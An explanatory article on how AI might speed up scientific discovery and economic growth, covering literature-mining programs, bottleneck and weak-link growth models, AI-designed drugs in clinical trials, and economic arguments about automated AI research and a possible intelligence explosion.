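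An AI tool that covers every option can still narrow research if its predictions are much better for some options than for others. AlphaFold, for example, has less evidence to use when a protein has few known relatives. Scientists who reasonably trust the more confident predictions will then gradually return to familiar proteins. A program that marks its uncertain predictions can reduce this problem, because laboratories can collect data on those cases. Hao and colleagues want developers to build AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of observations as well as analyse existing ones.

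Scientists also have career reasons to choose subjects with plenty of data. If papers that use AI earn more citations, a young researcher takes a risk by choosing a subject with no dataset. Better tools won't remove that risk unless the people who award jobs and grants reward researchers who take it.

### Programs that look where people do not

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who also worked on the *Nature* study, have tried to build programs designed to avoid crowded areas of research. They took the idea from the information scientist Don Swanson. In the 1980s Swanson noticed that one group of researchers had linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another group knew that fish oil makes blood thinner. Few people read both literatures. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported him.

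Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, began by predicting what scientists would discover next. Their program takes random walks through the literature. It starts from a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. From that paper it picks a random author or material, then another paper involving that author or material, and so on. If many walks from the property reach a certain material, researchers probably have the contacts and experience to connect the two.

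They gave the program only papers from before 2001 and asked it for 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. Its predictions matched later discoveries about twice as often as those of a program that used only the text of the papers. It did 43 percent better at predicting which existing drugs might treat other diseases. The gap was largest for Covid-19, where 36 to 38 percent of the drugs it proposed had entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 percent for the text-only program. One was the hormone progesterone, which the walks reached through research on differences between male and female patients.

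A drug's entry into a trial shows that experts thought it was worth testing, but not that it works. This program predicts what people will do, so laboratories that followed it would sooner try the ideas that people were going to try anyway, without widening the range of research.

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, used a similar map for the opposite purpose. They scored each candidate for plausibility, based on how closely the literature's language associates the material with the property, and for distance, based on how many steps through authors and papers separate the two. A setting called β (beta), from −1 to 1, determines how much distance counts and in which direction. At zero, only plausibility counts. Below zero, the program ranks candidates close to the experts higher, and above zero it ranks distant ones higher.

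Suppose material A scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.1 for distance, and material B scores 0.8 and 0.9. When β is 0, A ranks first. When β is 0.2, plausibility has a weight of 0.8 and distance a weight of 0.2, so A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.82. The program then recommends B, which is almost as plausible as A but much less likely to occur to experts in the field. When β is 1, plausibility has no weight, and the program may propose nonsense.

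In tests on past literature, a higher β led to proposals that scientists were less likely to publish later. For most of the properties and 70 percent of the diseases, scientists also took longer to reach the proposals they did publish. Because this shows only that the proposals were unusual, the two researchers judged their quality with theoretical scores, which they could obtain for about 45 percent of the properties. For materials that turn heat into electricity, the scores came from physical calculations of performance. For drugs, they measured how close a compound's targets lie to the disease in a network of interacting proteins.

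As β rose above zero, the number of proposals that scientists later published fell sharply, but the proposals' theoretical scores held up until β reached about 0.4. For some properties, the program's proposals even scored higher than the materials scientists had published. The best balance was usually at a β between 0.2 and 0.3.

These scores are a weaker test than a laboratory experiment, because a compound can act near the right proteins and still fail to help patients. Some combinations may also be missing from the literature because somebody tried them without success and never published the result, in which case the program would keep recommending them. Finally, someone has to agree to run the experiments, and the scientists who rated AI's hypotheses preferred the ones closest to their own ideas, which a program that avoids the crowd is designed not to offer.

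## From faster research to economic growth

Economists who agree about what AI can do in a laboratory still forecast very different effects on growth. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the work AI leaves to people and how long early gains last.

### Why growth has needed more and more researchers

For half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years. Bloom and his colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining this pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. For the United States as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

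Romer's formula, in which a fixed number of scientists keeps knowledge growing at a steady pace, doesn't allow for this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version that does, with numbers taken from Bloom's work:

growth rate of knowledge = q × R / A³

R is the amount of resources spent on research, A is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. If A doubles, the same research produces an eighth as much growth.

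If AI made all research ten times as productive overnight and then stopped improving, knowledge would at first grow ten times as fast. The gain would shrink as A rose, and growth would return to its old rate once A was 2.15 times as large as it would otherwise have been, because 2.15³ is about 10. Faster growth would therefore last only if AI kept improving or took over more and more of the research. Under Romer's formula, by contrast, the same AI would raise growth tenfold permanently.

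### What the forecasters expect

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and machines, by a total of at most 0.55 percent over ten years. He bases this on the share of tasks that AI can do and the saving on each. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that he separates easy tasks, which a program can learn because success is easy to verify, from hard ones that depend on judging the context. He leaves out changes to science because he thinks large advances there are unlikely within ten years.

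Science is only part of the disagreement. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, which over a decade is about 13 times his figure.

Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That would be a tenfold speed-up, but only in those fields. He has also written that people should ask which other factors limit progress when intelligence is plentiful, which is partly what the economists are asking.

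Chad Jones's work appears on both sides of this debate. In 2024 he wrote about AI raising growth to "perhaps 10 percent per year", but as a thought experiment about how much danger would be worth accepting for such growth. His model with Tonetti is a forecast of sorts, and it is much more cautious. Agrawal and colleagues report that in an early version, output is 4 percent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. Jones and Tonetti lowered the 40-year figure to 13 percent in their March 2026 draft, and in May Jones (2026) put it at 15 percent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

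Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects the transformation to take decades. Past growth supports his view. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

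### A speed limit for research

If AI makes the two years of design in a ten-year drug project instantaneous, a team finishes only a quarter more drugs in the same time. In general, if a project takes time T and a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, the time left is (1 − s) × T, and the speed rises by

T / ((1 − s) × T) = 1 / (1 − s)

The maximum speed-up is 1.5 for s = 1/3 and about 1.05 for s = 0.05. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Real tools fall short of it because none is instantaneous. A tenfold speed-up of the kind Amodei predicts would require cutting the total time by 90 percent.

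In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman supposes, for illustration, that reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a biomedical project's time. A program that did both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. The rest of the time includes waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant, recruiting patients, getting ethical approval and breeding mice, which in some studies must also grow old before researchers can measure anything.

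This is compatible with the four-factor model of discovery, in which a tenfold gain in any one stage is a tenfold gain overall because the stages are multiplied together. The two formulas describe different kinds of improvement. Suppose a candidate drug takes one year to design and nine to test, and one in ten succeeds. Each success then takes 100 years of work. If AI makes design instantaneous, the time falls to 90 years, a productivity gain of 11 percent. If AI instead raises the success rate to two in ten without speeding up either step, the time falls to 50 years, because the company repeats every step half as often for each success.

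So the product fits a change in how often attempts succeed, and the sum fits a change in how long each step takes.

### How much of the work AI takes over

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has built a useful framework for putting these pieces together. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that predicting AI's effect on a field requires estimating what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back progress.

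He measures the strength of the bottlenecks by the kind of average that turns performance on many tasks into overall progress. In an ordinary average, excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another. In a harmonic average, the weak tasks dominate. If a team has a productivity of 1 at half its tasks and becomes infinitely good at the other half, its ordinary average is infinite, but its harmonic average is

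2 / (1/1 + 1/∞) = 2

In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, summed this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities."

An earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that the harmonic average was about right for the typical field, among hundreds in science and technology. The study looked at differences between people on a team, so applying its result to machines is an assumption. He also argues that statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economists do not seem to understand the economy ten times faster.

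About a third of American research spending goes on things other than staff. If all of that became infinitely productive, the simple rule says research would become 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories could then spend the freed third of their budgets on the remaining work, which would get 50% more money. The total gain would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The second gain is possible only where more money speeds up the work, which it can't do for a study that has to wait for mice to age. Much of the non-staff spending also goes on buildings, microscopes and materials. If AI could replace only half of the non-staff spending, the limit would be 1.44.

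AI makes a much bigger difference when it also takes over tasks from people. The table assumes a harmonic average and an AI that is infinitely good at everything it does.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Share of original spending still on human tasks | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 percent | 2.25 times |
| A quarter | 50 percent | 4 times |
| Half | 33 percent | 9 times |
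| 90 percent | 7 percent | 225 times |

However capable AI becomes, it can speed up research tenfold only after taking over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks matters more than getting better at them. If AI has taken over 60 percent of the tasks, it would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold speed-up, but at 80 percent it would have to become only about 10 times as productive. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data centre would not produce a tenfold acceleration in a field where most human research tasks must be done outside a computer.

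The framework also explains why mathematics has moved so much faster than medicine, since a computer can do almost every task in a proof. It allows for gains that are well short of tenfold but still large. An economy growing at 1.8 percent a year becomes about 15 times richer in 150 years, while one growing at 2.6 percent becomes about 47 times richer.

### Weak links across the economy

Faster research does not necessarily speed up economic growth. People need food, housing and care as well as new medicines, and as some sectors get cheaper, the ones that improve slowly come to dominate spending. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow sectors then hold back the economy.

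Chad Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to everything an economy produces, and call the slow tasks weak links. Under moderate bottlenecks, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If machines did all cognitive work, which is roughly a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by 50 percent under the same bottlenecks, and by less than 20 percent under the stronger ones that Jones and Tonetti think realistic.

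Their account of past growth explains why they still expect some acceleration. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy gains each time machines take over a task from people. They estimate that American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if automation had stopped that year. New ideas also make more tasks worth automating, and automation in turn helps to produce ideas.

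That history depends on what they admit is a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines were doing each year. When they assume automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The forecast is just as sensitive to the speed of automation. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Jones's slides from May give 13 percent for 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the critic Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why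 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the gap between the two camps to weak links.

Long-run growth depends on whether any tasks stay with people permanently. Jones and Tonetti suggest comforting a confused patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building as possible examples. If 5 percent of tasks were like that and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise to about 3.6 times its initial level. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which is half a percent a year in their model.

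### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug development is a good test of the idea of a speed limit, because AI has affected design most, while the trials still involve patients. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI services to drug makers.

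Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, the drug that showed a benefit in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in 2025, is the furthest along. AI picked the protein to target and designed the molecule, its developers write in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*. Fibrosis normally reduces the amount of air a patient can breathe out in one breath. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more on average. The trial had only 71 patients, spread over several groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A larger Phase 3 trial began on 7 July 2026.

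*A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, on the unofficial website Rentosertib Tracker, reports that it took 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for preclinical testing, and about five years to go from target to Phase 3. Insilico says the design stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. If that is right, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years. On a process that takes 10 to 15 years, this is a speed-up of 7 to 33 percent. Even if the design had taken no time, reaching Phase 3 would have taken about 3.5 years.

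An analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and eight had completed Phase 2. The company Recursion has a drug in Phase 2 that reduced the growths caused by an inherited bowel disease by 43 to 53 percent.

Some counts of AI-designed drugs depend on what qualifies as AI. Takeda's zasocitinib beat an approved drug in a large psoriasis trial in June 2026, and the company could submit it to the regulator within months. Its design goes back to physics-based calculations of how tightly a molecule binds, which some people consider AI and others don't.

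The evidence so far fits the speed limit. Drug design has become faster, but the wait for patients is no shorter, which is why Oettl says the bottleneck has moved from design to trials. Nobody knows yet whether AI-designed drugs fail less often. The counts above don't give a success rate, since many of the trials are still running. If the success rate turns out to be much higher, the product formula would apply, and the gain could be far larger than the time saved on design.

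### Speeding up the slow steps

Optimists reply that bottlenecks can be eased. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI for drug design. The company built its own facility for animal tests, got its protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman argues that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory. The example also shows that a company with enough motivation can make a slow step much faster, and companies have a reason to do so when ideas are easy to generate.

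Some delays are purely administrative. Blekhman thinks scientists would save more time if funding agencies approved proposals within four weeks of submission than if an AI analysed their data ten times faster. Better models can't make agencies do this, but impatience with the agencies might grow if hypotheses pile up untested.

Oettl compares AI in research with the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old building, where belts carried power from a central shaft to machines on several floors. The large gains came 30 to 40 years after the technology arrived, when owners built single-storey factories with a motor on each machine. If laboratories take as long to reorganise, Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years and Amodei closer to the truth about the century.

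Some steps will take just as long however research is reorganised. A trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. AI might help find such signs, but proving them reliable also requires long trials.

### AI that does AI research

Slow physical steps matter least in software. As Oettl points out, a program can go through the whole cycle from question to test thousands of times without any physical work. Many optimists therefore expect AI to speed up AI research first, and the improved AI to speed up everything else.

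Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In this scenario, AI systems do research that makes AI more efficient, so the same computers can run more automated researchers, which make AI more efficient again.

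Ideas also get harder to find in AI, so the loop sustains itself only if each round's gains outweigh the added difficulty. Economists measure this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes AI 2.8 times as efficient (2 to the power of 1.5), which provides more than enough automated researchers for the next doubling. If r is 0.5, AI becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, and each round is weaker than the last.

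Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues say the data behind these estimates are limited.

They also list possible obstacles. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a year's progress in five weeks, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. A shortage of computing power for experiments could be a worse obstacle. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. Software improvements might be enough if small experiments predict what works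 at large scale.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that growth continues only if AI becomes cheaper to run as well as smarter, so that the number of automated researchers rises. If that number is fixed, progress eventually slows, as it does in models of the human economy with a fixed population.

Judgment could be a bottleneck here as well. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if agents can do only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste, extra computing power becomes less and less valuable. In this year's tests, agents did the engineering well but gave up on good ideas too early.

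But AI's share of the work is rising quickly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In Benjamin Jones's table, taking over a quarter of human tasks allows at most a fourfold speed-up. If the share kept rising at that pace, it would pass half within another six months, and his limit would then allow a tenfold gain. The remaining tasks are probably the hardest, so the rise may slow.

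This moving boundary is the optimists' best answer to the weak-links argument. Tom Davidson and three other economists modelled software and hardware research with bottlenecks, and growth can still explode in their model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which compares such models, concludes that automation has to advance fast enough for this to happen. A weak link holds back growth only until a machine replaces it, and in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once the last weak link is automated.

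### From better AI to a richer world

Research effort has already grown enormously without raising growth, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, and new ideas still face barriers before anyone uses them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), however, argues that it would be a strong assumption to expect little from hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers. Both points fit the formula with A³. If AI multiplied the world's research effort by 100 in every field, knowledge would eventually be about 4.6 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is a very large gain but much smaller than the increase in effort.

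Reaching it would require automated researchers to do everything human ones do, including experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people might not speed up technological progress much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and satisfy regulators. Chad Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long this can take. They completed a desert race in 2005, but more than twenty years later most cars still have drivers.

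GDP would also leave out part of what Amodei predicts. If AI helped researchers find treatments for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, people might gain many years of healthy life, but most of that benefit would not appear in output per person. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more to human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth.
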